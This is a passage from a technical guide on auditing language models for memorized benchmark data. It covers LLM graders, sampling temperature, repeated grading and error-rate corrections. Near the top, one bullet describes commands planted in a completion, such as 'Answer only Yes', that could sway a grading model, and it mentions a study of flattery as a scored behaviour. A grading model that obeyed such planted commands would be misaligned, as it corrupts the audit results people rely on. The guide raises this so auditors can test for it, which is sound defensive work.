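- **Long texts.** Golchin and colleagues chose datasets with items of a few dozen tokens, so their 5% says little about whole pages. A grader might overlook one changed sentence in a long copy, or give too much weight to the opening. An auditor can insert a change near the beginning, middle and end of a long passage and compare the results.
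- **Instructions in the completion.** A completion from a web page or a collection of prompts may contain a command such as "Answer only Yes", which the grader could follow. Biskupski and Kleber explicitly leave attacks on the judge out of their study. Thakur and colleagues provide a hint of the danger, since some of their judges marked the bare answers "Yes" and "Sure" as correct on many questions. To test for this, an auditor can add commands to completions that are clearly inexact and count how many labels change.
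- **A model grading its own output.** GPT-4 graded its own completions in both studies of this task. It agreed with the experts on more partitions for itself than for GPT-3.5, but the difference is a single partition.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* offers some indirect evidence on self-grading. GPT-5.6-Sol graded its own answers and those of three other models. It gave full marks more often than people did, by 2.0 points for its own answers and by 0.9 to 1.5 points for the other models' answers. A gap this small could easily be chance. Favouritism may also matter less when the grader only compares two texts, since the better-written text has no advantage. A fair test would have several models grade the same completions, including their own. *UDHRBench* (2026), which covers human rights, does this with four models.

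### Combining code, a grader and people

The best published design for checking a grader comes from a study of factual questions. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three language models and needed to know which ones were correct. They divided the work as follows:

1. A program compared each answer with the reference, after normalizing it, and accepted exact matches.
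2. A fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the rest. It was larger than the three audited models and belonged to a different family.
3. The researchers labelled 540 answers that the grader had accepted and 540 that it had rejected.
4. They weighted the results to reflect how common each group was in the full data.

The equal samples were necessary because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1. A random sample of 1,000 answers would have contained only about 16 correct ones.

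For questions about whom a person had married, the program accepted 669 answers as exact matches and the grader accepted another 2,887. The researchers sampled 135 of the grader's matches and confirmed 129, or about 96%. That suggests about 2,757 of the 2,887 were right, which gives a precision of 96% once the exact matches are included. Exact matching alone would have found only about a fifth of the correct answers. Across the four kinds of question, precision ranged from 91% to 100%.

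The estimate of how many correct answers the grader missed is much weaker. The grader rejected 311,324 answers about marriages, and the researchers found no mistakes in a sample of 135, so they report a recall of 100%. But that sample is compatible with an error rate of up to 2.7%, or about 8,400 missed answers, so the true recall could be as low as 29%. Combining the samples from all four kinds of question gives 540 rejections without a mistake, but the highest error rate compatible with that result would still put recall for the marriage answers at about 62%. The true recall is probably much higher, since most wrong answers are obviously wrong, though Gekhman and colleagues accept that it is likely to be slightly below 100%.

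Completion tests have the same difficulty whenever most completions are inexact. A random sample of those graded inexact will consist mainly of texts that nobody could mistake for a match. The auditor can check them more efficiently by dividing them by similarity score and having people read a larger share of the high-scoring ones, where missed near-exact matches are most likely. The auditor then weights each group by its real size, as before. People should still read some of the low-scoring completions, because experts may accept a match with a modest ROUGE-L, as the Hotmail and Normandy pairs show.

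Weighting also reveals errors that overall agreement would hide. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) had three annotators check samples of an AI agent's successes and failures without seeing the grader's verdicts. On one set of tasks, the weighted agreement was 96%, but the grader put the success rate at 5.8% and the annotators put it at 8.3%, so the grader's figure was almost a third too low.

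A stricter grading prompt can reduce errors before people check anything. Gekhman and colleagues found that neither a plain prompt nor a general request to reason step by step worked well enough, so they wrote a short decision tree specifying what the grader should check first, when it should stop and when it should report an error. They also compared the grader's reasoning with its final answer, because it sometimes reached the right conclusion and then output the wrong letter. With a decision tree for completions, the grader could check numbers, names and negations before judging whether the wording is close enough.

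Asking the same model to check its own work is less promising. Biskupski and Kleber asked six models to review and correct their own first verdicts, and nearly every combination of model and prompt became less accurate. A different model is more useful as a second grader, mainly for choosing which completions people should read. If two graders from different model families disagree about a pair, the pair is probably near the border between labels. People should also check some pairs on which both graders agree, since two models can make the same mistake.

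## Temperature and repeated grading

A grader can give the same pair of texts different labels on different runs, and the audited model's completions also vary between runs. Much of this variation depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The auditor has to choose a temperature for both the grader and the audited model. The audited model's temperature changes what the test measures because it affects which completions are graded, while the grader's temperature mainly affects how consistent the labels are.

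### How temperature changes a model's choices

Before choosing a token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides each logit z by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the chatbot has written the lighthouse sentence as far as "in green" and only three tokens can follow. "Ink" has a logit of 2, "pencil" has 1 and "paint" has 0.

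| Temperature | "ink" | "pencil" | "paint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The formula divides by the temperature, so it doesn't work at 0, and software uses greedy decoding instead. Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability. "Ink" is the most probable token in every row, but its lead shrinks as the temperature rises.

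These differences multiply over a long remainder. If a model at temperature 1 gives each correct token of a 50-token remainder a 90% probability and one other token the remaining 10%, it has about a 0.5% chance of reproducing the whole remainder. At temperature 0.5, the probability of each correct token rises to 98.8%, and the chance of reproducing the whole remainder rises to 54%. At temperature 2, the probability of each correct token falls to 75%, and the chance of reproducing the whole remainder falls to less than one in a million.

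### Greedy decoding and repeated sampling

Greedy decoding produces one completion for each prefix, so a test takes little compute and is fairly easy to repeat. But it can miss text that the model would often produce. Suppose the chatbot starts the second lighthouse sentence with "The" 60% of the time and "Its" 40% of the time. After "Its", it has a 75% chance of reproducing the rest of the sentence. The full remainder therefore has a probability of 30%, but greedy decoding never produces it because it always starts with "The". Lowering the temperature only partway, to 0.5 for example, also makes a match less likely to begin, since the chance of "Its" falls from 40% to 31%.

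Sampling several completions solves this problem. If a remainder has probability q, the chance that at least one of n independent samples reproduces it is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A remainder with a 30% probability of being generated in each sample has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples. If the probability is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 samples to reach a 95% chance.

Researchers call this approach probabilistic extraction. It replaces a yes-or-no result with a probability, or with the number of samples a tester would need. An auditor who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate q without sampling, but most auditors of commercial chatbots have only the samples.

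Barmina and colleagues show how much repeated sampling can add. They took ten samples for each prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and counted outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with a training document. The prompts included training prefixes, everyday sentences, and sentences that resembled the training data but came from sources the models had not trained on. The ranges in the table cover four pairings of model and training data. The last column applies the formula to the rates for single outputs, as if every prompt had the same chance of success.

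| Prompt | Single outputs with a long match | Prompts with a long match in at least one of ten outputs | Expected if all prompts had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% | 4–9% |
| Sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% | 13–25% |
| Training prefix | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% | 61–77% |

For training prefixes, the observed rates are far below those in the last column. The long matches must therefore come from a minority of prompts, some of which produce training text in many of their ten outputs. For everyday sentences, the matches are spread much more evenly across prompts. An auditor therefore can't use the average rate for single outputs to work out how many texts ten samples would expose.

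Barmina and colleagues also set top-p to 0.95. At each step, this setting keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the others. Like the 40-token limit in the *Gatsby* test, it can rule out an exact match, however many samples the tester takes.

More samples also produce more lucky matches. If a predictable text that the model never memorized has a 5% chance of an exact match in one sample, it has about a 40% chance of at least one in ten. An auditor who counts a text as reproduced when any of ten samples matches it should also sample each matched control ten times.

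### High temperatures and long texts

A high temperature can hide even thoroughly memorized text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by contaminating models on purpose. They trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test split of MATH, a collection of competition problems, then tested the models on those problems and counted correct answers.

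The most contaminated models scored close to 100% with greedy decoding. These scores reflected memorization, since they fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Scores stayed stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then dropped quickly. Between temperatures 0 and 1, they fell by a factor of about two for models trained on ten copies or fewer, and up to 40 for heavily contaminated models. At temperature 1, a model trained on 1,000 copies did no better than an uncontaminated one.

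Raising the temperature reduced accuracy most on long solutions. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, going from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by about 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain this with the model's loss on each token of the correct solution, which is the negative logarithm of that token's probability. They find that the loss at position t usually follows this pattern:

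loss(t) ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

E is the loss that remains however far the model has got into the solution, and α is how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. Adding up the losses gives the probability of reproducing a solution of ℓ tokens:

P(ℓ) ≈ exp(−E(ℓ − 1) − A(ℓ^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α))

If E is above zero, the probability of reproducing a solution in full falls exponentially with its length. An E of just 0.02, with no other loss, leaves more than a one-in-three chance of reproducing 50 tokens but only about a 0.03% chance of reproducing 400. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the probability still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the loss on later tokens shrinks so quickly that the probability levels off, and even a very long solution has a real chance of appearing in full. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that a temperature of T changes α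 to about α/T, so a higher temperature can push α below 1 and make a model that could reproduce solutions of any length fail on long ones.

High-temperature sampling removes most of the advantage that contamination gives a model on a benchmark, so it has been called a "truth serum". The name is misleading for an audit of memorization, because the text is still in the model but fewer completions reveal it. Larger models may keep reproducing memorized text at higher temperatures, so the exact temperatures probably don't carry over to them. Still, if an auditor can test a chatbot only at temperature 1, finding no long matches is weaker evidence against memorization than the same result with greedy decoding.

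### How often a grader changes its verdict

The clearest measurements of an unsteady grader come from a different task. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models decide which of two answers to a question was better. Each model judged the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

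flip rate = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N

Here, n_A, n_B and n_tie are the numbers of verdicts for the first answer, the second answer and a tie, and N is the total. For completions, an auditor would count exact, near-exact and inexact labels instead.

| Judge | Average flip rate at temperature 1 | Average flip rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

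Flip rates varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. At temperature 1, the median flip rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%, and a few verdicts were close to random.

Yagubyan interprets the averages as the share of verdicts that would change if someone ran the evaluation again. The chance that any one pair's verdict would change is higher than its flip rate. If a grader labels a completion near-exact 43 times out of 50 and inexact the other seven, the flip rate is 14%, but two gradings chosen at random disagree about a quarter of the time, because either could be the unusual one.

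The figures for temperature 0 need some caution because a flip rate based on ten verdicts tends to be lower than one based on 50. A small sample is more likely to look one-sided. If the judge is evenly split on a question, the expected flip rate is about 44% with 50 verdicts and 38% with ten. This bias is much too small to explain the drop for GPT-4o-mini, but it probably exaggerates the improvement slightly.

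Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some flips may come from the order rather than randomness. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% on one question. A judge that always chose the first answer would produce the same rate if each order came up five times. A completion grader always receives the reference and the candidate in the same order, so it wouldn't have flips caused by shuffling.

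The answers in this experiment were also hard to separate by design, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Most completions are much easier to grade because they either copy the remainder or have little in common with it. A completion grader would probably have a low flip rate overall but a high one for completions on the border between near-exact and inexact. There seems to be no published measurement of either rate.

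### Why temperature 0 still allows changes

In theory, greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input. But computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

A language model performs billions of such additions for each token. A commercial service usually processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size can affect how its software divides the sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on how busy the service is. This usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can determine which one ranks first, and every later token then follows from a different text. A grader that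 writes an explanation before its label has many more chances to diverge than one that answers with a single word.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score answers at temperature 0 and found that averaging eight scores gave noticeably different results from using one. This is clear evidence that repeated scores of the same answer sometimes differed, since averaging identical scores would have changed nothing.

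Yagubyan suggests that rounding on the provider's hardware is the likely cause of the variation, as do Lail and Markham, but neither study tests this. Lail and Markham also mention that they had no seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices. That shouldn't matter with true greedy decoding, which makes no random choices. An auditor who runs an open model on her own hardware can remove most of the variation by keeping the batch size and software the same.

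### A steady grader can still be wrong

A grader that always labels "The dog waited at the top" near-exact has a flip rate of zero but is wrong every time. Lowering the temperature makes a grader give its most probable answer more often, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose that at temperature 1, a grader has a 60% probability of answering "Yes" for a pair and a 40% probability of answering "No". At temperature 0 it always answers "Yes", which raises its accuracy on that pair from 60% to 100% if "Yes" is correct and lowers it from 40% to zero if "No" is correct.

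Over many pairs, these gains and losses can cancel out. This may be why studies from 2026 mostly find that temperature has little effect on how well a grader's judgements agree with a standard:

- Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had a model score how much 30 responses flattered the user. It scored each response five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of those five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The correlation between the average score and the intended level of flattery stayed at about 0.88.
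- Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models with 12 human raters on 150 items from six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 5, agreement for a Llama model stayed between 0.74 and 0.77 at temperatures from 0.1 to 1. For a Gemini model, it stayed between 0.78 and 0.82.
- Lail and Markham's GPT-5.4 judge was right 71 to 73% of the time with a single score per answer, at every temperature they tried.

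The result from Bohacek and colleagues is less reassuring than it looks, because they averaged five scores before computing the correlation, which removes much of the noise in a single score. Their responses also came from three widely separated levels of flattery, which makes them easy to rank.

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) report more mixed evidence in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*. They measured how well three leading models agreed about the quality of written work at 11 temperatures, and they describe agreement as largely unaffected by temperature. But in the part of the study that compares two ways of grading, the average correlation under the ordinary method fell from 0.70 at temperature 0 to 0.66 at 0.3 and 0.52 at 1. This substantial fall is what one would expect when each grader's scores become noisier.

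These studies are about flattery, quality and preference, where a scale has many points and the standard is often a matter of opinion. None of them graded completions against a remainder. They still suggest that an auditor shouldn't expect a lower temperature to correct a grader's mistakes. Tiwari's two small graders show the same thing, since they were consistent but too generous.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as randomness. Yagubyan rewrote the judging instructions without changing their meaning and tested both versions on ten questions with each of the two judges. The most common verdict changed in five of the 20 comparisons. The two judges also preferred different answers on seven of the 29 questions. Repeating the same prompt with the same model can't reveal either difference.

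### Combining several gradings

An auditor can grade each completion several times and keep the most common label, but this helps only on pairs where the grader already tends to give the correct label. If the grader is right on a pair 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three gradings is right 90% of the time and a majority of 11 is right 99% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35% and 25%.

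Yagubyan estimated how many votes it takes to get a steady result. At temperature 1, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts 87% of the time on average. The majority of three votes matched it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 votes. On the 15 least steady questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes. These figures measure agreement with the same judge's majority, which may be wrong. Yagubyan recommends at least ten gradings at temperature 0, although the estimates come from verdicts at temperature 1. Fewer votes would probably be enough at temperature 0, where most verdicts barely vary.

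Lail and Markham compared combined gradings with correct answers. For each of about 1,700 questions, their judge scored four answers from 1 to 10, and they counted it as right if the best answer had the highest score.

| Temperature | One score per answer | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 77.1% |
| 1 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Averaging helped more at temperature 1 because the eight scores differed more. At temperature 0, most of the extra scores were presumably identical to the first and added no information. An auditor who grades each pair once loses little by choosing temperature 0, but one who combines several gradings may do better with a higher temperature.

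The gain for completion labels will probably be smaller than the table suggests. Lail and Markham counted every tie for first place as an error, and at temperature 1, ties fell from 20.4% of questions with one score to 4.5% with eight. Part of the improvement therefore comes from averages tying less often than whole numbers. In the most extreme case, where every tie was between the best answer and one other, breaking ties at random would have given about 82% accuracy with one score and 84% with eight. The real effect of averaging on the judge's accuracy is therefore between two and ten points. Completion labels have no such fine scale, and if a program has already found the exact matches, an odd number of votes between near-exact and inexact can't tie.

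At temperature 1, three scores achieved 78.4% accuracy, about two-thirds of the improvement gained with eight. Eight scores cost about five times as much as one, rather than eight times, because the service charged for the input only once. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what to look for raised accuracy with a single score by three points, at almost no extra cost. For grading completions, a clear definition of a near-exact match, with examples that just qualify and examples that just miss, is probably a better first step than collecting more scores.

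Repeated gradings can also show where a grader is uncertain. An auditor might grade each completion three times and, instead of taking the majority label, have a person read every pair whose labels differ. This will miss many errors. In Lail and Markham's study, variation between scores was only a weak sign of a wrong judgement. It separated wrong judgements from right ones with a score of about 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A person should therefore also read a sample of the pairs that got the same label every time.

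If the service returns token probabilities and the grader answers with one word, a single request can replace dozens of repeated ones. A probability of 55% for "Yes" shows that the pair is borderline, whereas grading at temperature 0 without the probabilities would return only "Yes".

### Settings that an audit should record

Both studies that used GPT-4 to grade completions set the temperature to 0 for the audited models and the grader. They also used dated model versions from June 2023, and the second study limited each grading answer to ten tokens. These choices were sensible for repeatability, because a dated version doesn't change when the company updates its product, and a short answer leaves little room for two runs to differ. However, greedy decoding gives only one completion per prompt, so the audits could have missed text that the models would have produced in several of ten samples.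 People later corrected 5% of the labels, but that figure measures the grader's errors, not how many labels would have changed in a second run.

Some services now fix the temperature, especially for models that reason before they answer, so auditors can't always make the same choices. Lail and Markham could set GPT-5.4 to temperatures between 0 and 1, but they ran it with reasoning switched off. Song and colleagues used the same range for GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rules may be different for newer models and can differ between modes of one model, so an auditor has to check the documentation for the exact version she uses. Grading a few borderline pairs many times at two temperatures also helps, because matching flip rates may mean the service is ignoring the setting.

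When the temperature is fixed or unknown, the auditor can measure the variation instead, by taking several completions for each prefix and grading a sample of them repeatedly. For both the audited model and the grader, other auditors will need:

- the exact version, the provider and the dates of the test
- the temperature and top-p values, or a statement that the service didn't allow a choice
- the reasoning setting and the limit on output length
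- the full prompt, including any examples
- the number of completions for each prefix and gradings for each pair, with the rule for combining them
- every raw completion and label, including those that lost a vote

Even with a complete record, someone else may get different results. Lail and Markham, who used the OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure service, warn that Azure can change which deployment handles a request without notice. An auditor can check for such changes by grading the same small set of human-labelled pairs at the start and end of the audit.

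## From labelled completions to a verdict on a dataset

A label applies to one completion, but a benchmark auditor usually wants to know whether a model was trained on a whole partition, such as a test split with thousands of items. Golchin and Surdeanu use a rule that turns the labels of ten completions into a verdict on the partition.

### One exact match or two near-exact matches

A dataset partition counts as contaminated if ten randomly chosen items yield at least one exact match or at least two near-exact matches. Golchin and Surdeanu require a second near-exact match because many datasets draw on web text, where partial copies can occur by coincidence. They chose these numbers by intuition and accept that other auditors may prefer different ones.

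Ten items are a very small sample of a partition like XSum's training split, which has about 204,000. If one of the ten completions is an exact match, the 95% interval for the share of the partition that the model would complete exactly runs from 0.3% to 45%. If none is, the interval runs from 0 to 31%. These ranges mostly overlap, yet the first result leads to a verdict of "contaminated" and the second, if there are also no near-exact matches, to "clean". The verdict therefore doesn't show how much of the partition leaked, and a substantial leak is possible even when the verdict is "clean".

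### What the validation tested

Golchin and Surdeanu checked the two thresholds separately. For exact matches, they further trained three copies of GPT-3.5, each on 100 random items from the training split of one dataset. They used AG News, XSum and RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The experts had judged all three splits clean for GPT-3.5. After the extra training, each copy completed at least one item exactly. For near-exact matches, they tested GPT-4 on the training split of GSM8K, which OpenAI had disclosed as a source of training data, and found at least two near-exact matches.

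All four tests used partitions that the model had trained on, at least in part, so the validation can't show how often the rule flags a clean partition. The experiment shows that contaminated models produce exact matches, but it doesn't show whether uncontaminated models do too. It therefore doesn't establish that a single exact match is the "robust and undeniable" sign of contamination that Golchin and Surdeanu say it is.

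The conditions also made detection easier than it would be in a real audit. In the extra training data, a sentence naming the dataset and split came before each item, and the test prompt used almost the same words. A copy of the item on an ordinary web page may have no such introduction. The reported matches came from the 100 items used for training, whereas an auditor doesn't know which items leaked. A random sample of ten items would contain none of those 100 about two-thirds of the time for RTE, whose training split has 2,490 items, and more than 99% of the time for AG News, which has 120,000.

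The threshold of two near-exact matches has even less support, since it is based on one dataset. A threshold of one would have given the same verdict on GSM8K. The grader's agreement with experts on 14 of 14 partitions for GPT-4 and 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5 doesn't help choose between thresholds either, because the experts applied the same rule to their own labels.

### Comparing guided and general instructions

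Golchin and Surdeanu's alternative method, described earlier, compares completions of the same ten items under two instructions. With the guided instruction, the model receives the names of the dataset and partition and must finish the text exactly as it appears there. With the general instruction, it receives the same opening, and the same label if there is one, but only has to write a suitable ending. If the guided completions are significantly closer to the originals, measured by average ROUGE-L or BLEURT, the partition counts as contaminated.

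They use a bootstrap to test whether the two averages differ significantly. It resamples the existing scores with replacement to estimate how much the difference could vary by chance. They draw 10,000 resamples and count a difference as significant if its p-value is at most 0.05.

| Audited model | Score | Agreement with experts | Contaminated partitions found | Clean partitions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
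| GPT-4 | ROUGE-L | 13 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| GPT-4 | BLEURT | 11 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | ROUGE-L | 7 of 14 | 0 of 1 | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | BLEURT | 9 of 14 | 0 of 1 | 4 of 13 |

One of the BLEURT results for GPT-4 may be a mistake. The study marks the difference on RTE's validation split as significant but lists its p-value as 0.075. Treating the difference as not significant would raise agreement to 12 of 14.

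The method worked well for GPT-4 with ROUGE-L but poorly for GPT-3.5, where, with either score, it missed the only contaminated partition and flagged several the experts had judged clean. On the test split of Yelp, a collection of business reviews, naming the dataset raised GPT-3.5's average ROUGE-L only from 0.11 to 0.14. The bootstrap still gave a p-value of 0.000, although an average of 0.14 means the completions had very little in common with the originals. Some of these flags could be right, since the experts judged only the completions.

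The printed instructions differ in more than the dataset and partition names, because only the guided one includes a requirement to give the original text. This weakens Golchin and Surdeanu's argument that only contamination can explain an improvement, which assumes that the names are the only difference. The requirement might lead a model to stay closer to the wording of the prefix, which could raise its ROUGE-L without any memorization. Naming the dataset could also lead the model to follow that dataset's usual pattern, as in the WNLI example. A fairer comparison would include the requirement in both instructions and name a similar dataset in the unguided one.

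Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, tested the method on versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models, that they had deliberately contaminated with 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions. The comparison of instructions failed to detect the contamination. The models had trained only on the answers, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this made them unlikely to reproduce the questions. The result shows that the method can miss one kind of contamination, but it provides little evidence about datasets that a model has read in full. Yao and colleagues' test with hidden answer options also failed to identify the contaminated models.

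### How small error rates add up

Even a fairly accurate grader can cause many wrong verdicts under the ten-item rule. Suppose a partition is clean, every completion is inexact, and the grader wrongly labels each one near-exact with probability f. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least two in n completions is:

P(flag) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ − n × f × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

| Inexact completions labelled near-exact | Clean partitions flagged, 10 items | 20 items | 50 items |
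|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 8.6% | 26% | 72% |
| 10% | 26% | 61% | 97% |

The rule gets worse as the sample grows, because the number of errors rises but the threshold stays at two. An auditor testing 50 items therefore can't keep that threshold and would do better to set one on the match rate.

A single exact match is enough for a verdict, so the risk of a false verdict from correctly labelled chance matches grows even faster with the number of items. If each unseen item has probability e of an exact match, a clean partition is flagged with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ for n items. Anand measured a rate of 8.6% on recent competition problems when the model was given the first 80% of the text, which makes the probability of a flag about 59% for ten items. His 95% interval for the rate, 6.3% to 11.6%, gives a range of 48% to 71%.

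Real errors are unlikely to be equally common in every dataset. If the grader mislabels 10% of inexact completions in half of the datasets and none in the other half, its average error rate is still 5%, but it flags 13% of clean partitions instead of 8.6%. An average error rate measured on one mixture of datasets can therefore be misleading for another.

The rule can also miss contamination. If a model would reproduce 5% of a partition's items exactly and none of the others near-exactly, a sample of ten items has only a 40% chance of including at least one of that 5%. If the model would produce near-exact matches on 20% of items and no exact ones, a perfect grader would flag the partition 62% of the time. A grader that found only 80% of the near-exact matches, and made no other errors, would flag it 49% of the time.

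Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, provide a way to estimate how many items an audit needs. It depends on the share α of items that were in the training data and on how differently the model behaves on them. They measure the second quantity as the difference between the average scores on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation on unseen items. Calling this d, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detection, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, is roughly:

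m ≈ (2.486 / (α × d))²

Suppose an auditor finds matches on 40% of seen items and 5% of unseen ones, which makes d about 1.6. If a tenth of the partition was in the training data, the auditor needs about 240 items, assuming she already knows the rate for unseen items.

The formula is unreliable for small samples. In Shihab and colleagues' own experiments, the sample sizes it recommended failed in all nine cases that passed the validity checks. The example above shows why. If half the partition was in the training data, the formula recommends ten items. But with ten items, the auditor has to require three matches to keep false alarms below 5%, which leaves only about a 40% chance of detection. Shihab and colleagues got safer estimates by simulating the planned test, which an auditor can do before paying for any completions.

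### Correcting a match rate for grading errors

With a larger sample, the auditor can report the share of completions that match and correct it for the grader's known errors. Suppose the true match rate is θ. The grader's observed rate combines the real matches it finds with the non-matches it wrongly accepts:

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

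θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, where a test also produces false positives and false negatives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed match rate of 40% gives a corrected rate of (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or about 41%. An observed rate of 6% gives 0.01 / 0.85, or about 1%. The 40% rate barely changes because missed matches and false ones nearly cancel out. At 6%, almost all the completions are non-matches, so a 5% false-positive rate produces most of the reported matches. For this grader, the raw rate is too high whenever the true rate is below one-third and too low whenever it is above. An observed rate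 below 5% gives a negative corrected rate, which the auditor should report as zero.

The corrected figure needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the grader, since people measure sensitivity and specificity on a limited number of examples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimate the variance as:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

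Here, p is the observed rate among n completions, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ real matches, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ non-matches. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 graded completions and a separate human-labelled set of 100 matches and 100 non-matches. With the recommended small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval is about 35% to 47% for the first example and zero to about 6% for the second. In the second example, the auditor therefore can't tell whether there were any real matches.

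When matches are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so people should spend more of their time labelling non-matches. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten examples of each kind and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two. In the 6% example, their formula would assign about 183 of the 200 labels to non-matches and 17 to matches.

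*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, applies the correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then corrected its results on 65,704 pairs. Because pairs from the same paper aren't independent, they computed confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, while also varying the sensitivity and specificity. An auditor could do the same with completions by resampling whole source documents.

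### When the correction fails

The formula divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is close to zero for a grader that does little better than guessing, and small mistakes in the measured error rates then cause large mistakes in the corrected result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J next to every corrected result. J is 0.85 for the grader in the examples above.

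J can differ greatly between audited models, even for the same grader and questions. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one of Fiedler's two judge models, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. If an auditor measures the grader's error rates on one model's answers and uses them to correct the results for another, the corrected comparison can be worse than one based on the raw labels. In one of Fiedler's cases, the corrected comparison ranked the two audited models in the wrong order with high confidence.

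Completion audits probably have the same problem. A model that often paraphrases produces more borderline completions than one that either copies a text or writes something unrelated. An auditor comparing two models or two datasets should therefore have people label a sample from each.

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct the rate. People label a random sample of the graded completions, and the auditor subtracts the grader's average overcount in that sample from its rate on the full set. If the grader finds matches in 40% of all completions, but its rate in the sample is three points above the human rate, the corrected rate is 37%. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this method gives narrower intervals than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. In the 6% example, with 200 randomly chosen human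 labels, their formulas give a margin of about 3.4 points, compared with 4.0 for Rogan–Gladen.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference is biased if matches are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the full set. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows for such differences as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference is therefore better when the human labels come from a random sample from the same audit, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is better when the auditor deliberately collected extra matches.

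Neither method identifies which labels are wrong, and neither removes chance matches.

### Separate counts for exact and near-exact matches

If a program finds the exact matches, only the counts for the remaining completions need correcting. In the invented review of 1,000 completions described earlier, the grader had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 94% on the 700 completions that weren't exact matches. Correcting for these error rates lowers the near-exact count from 100 to 80 and leaves the exact count at 300. If the grader assigns all three labels itself, Lee, Zeng and colleagues show how to replace sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often it gives each label to each kind of completion. The table requires more human labels, especially for near-exact matches if they are rare.

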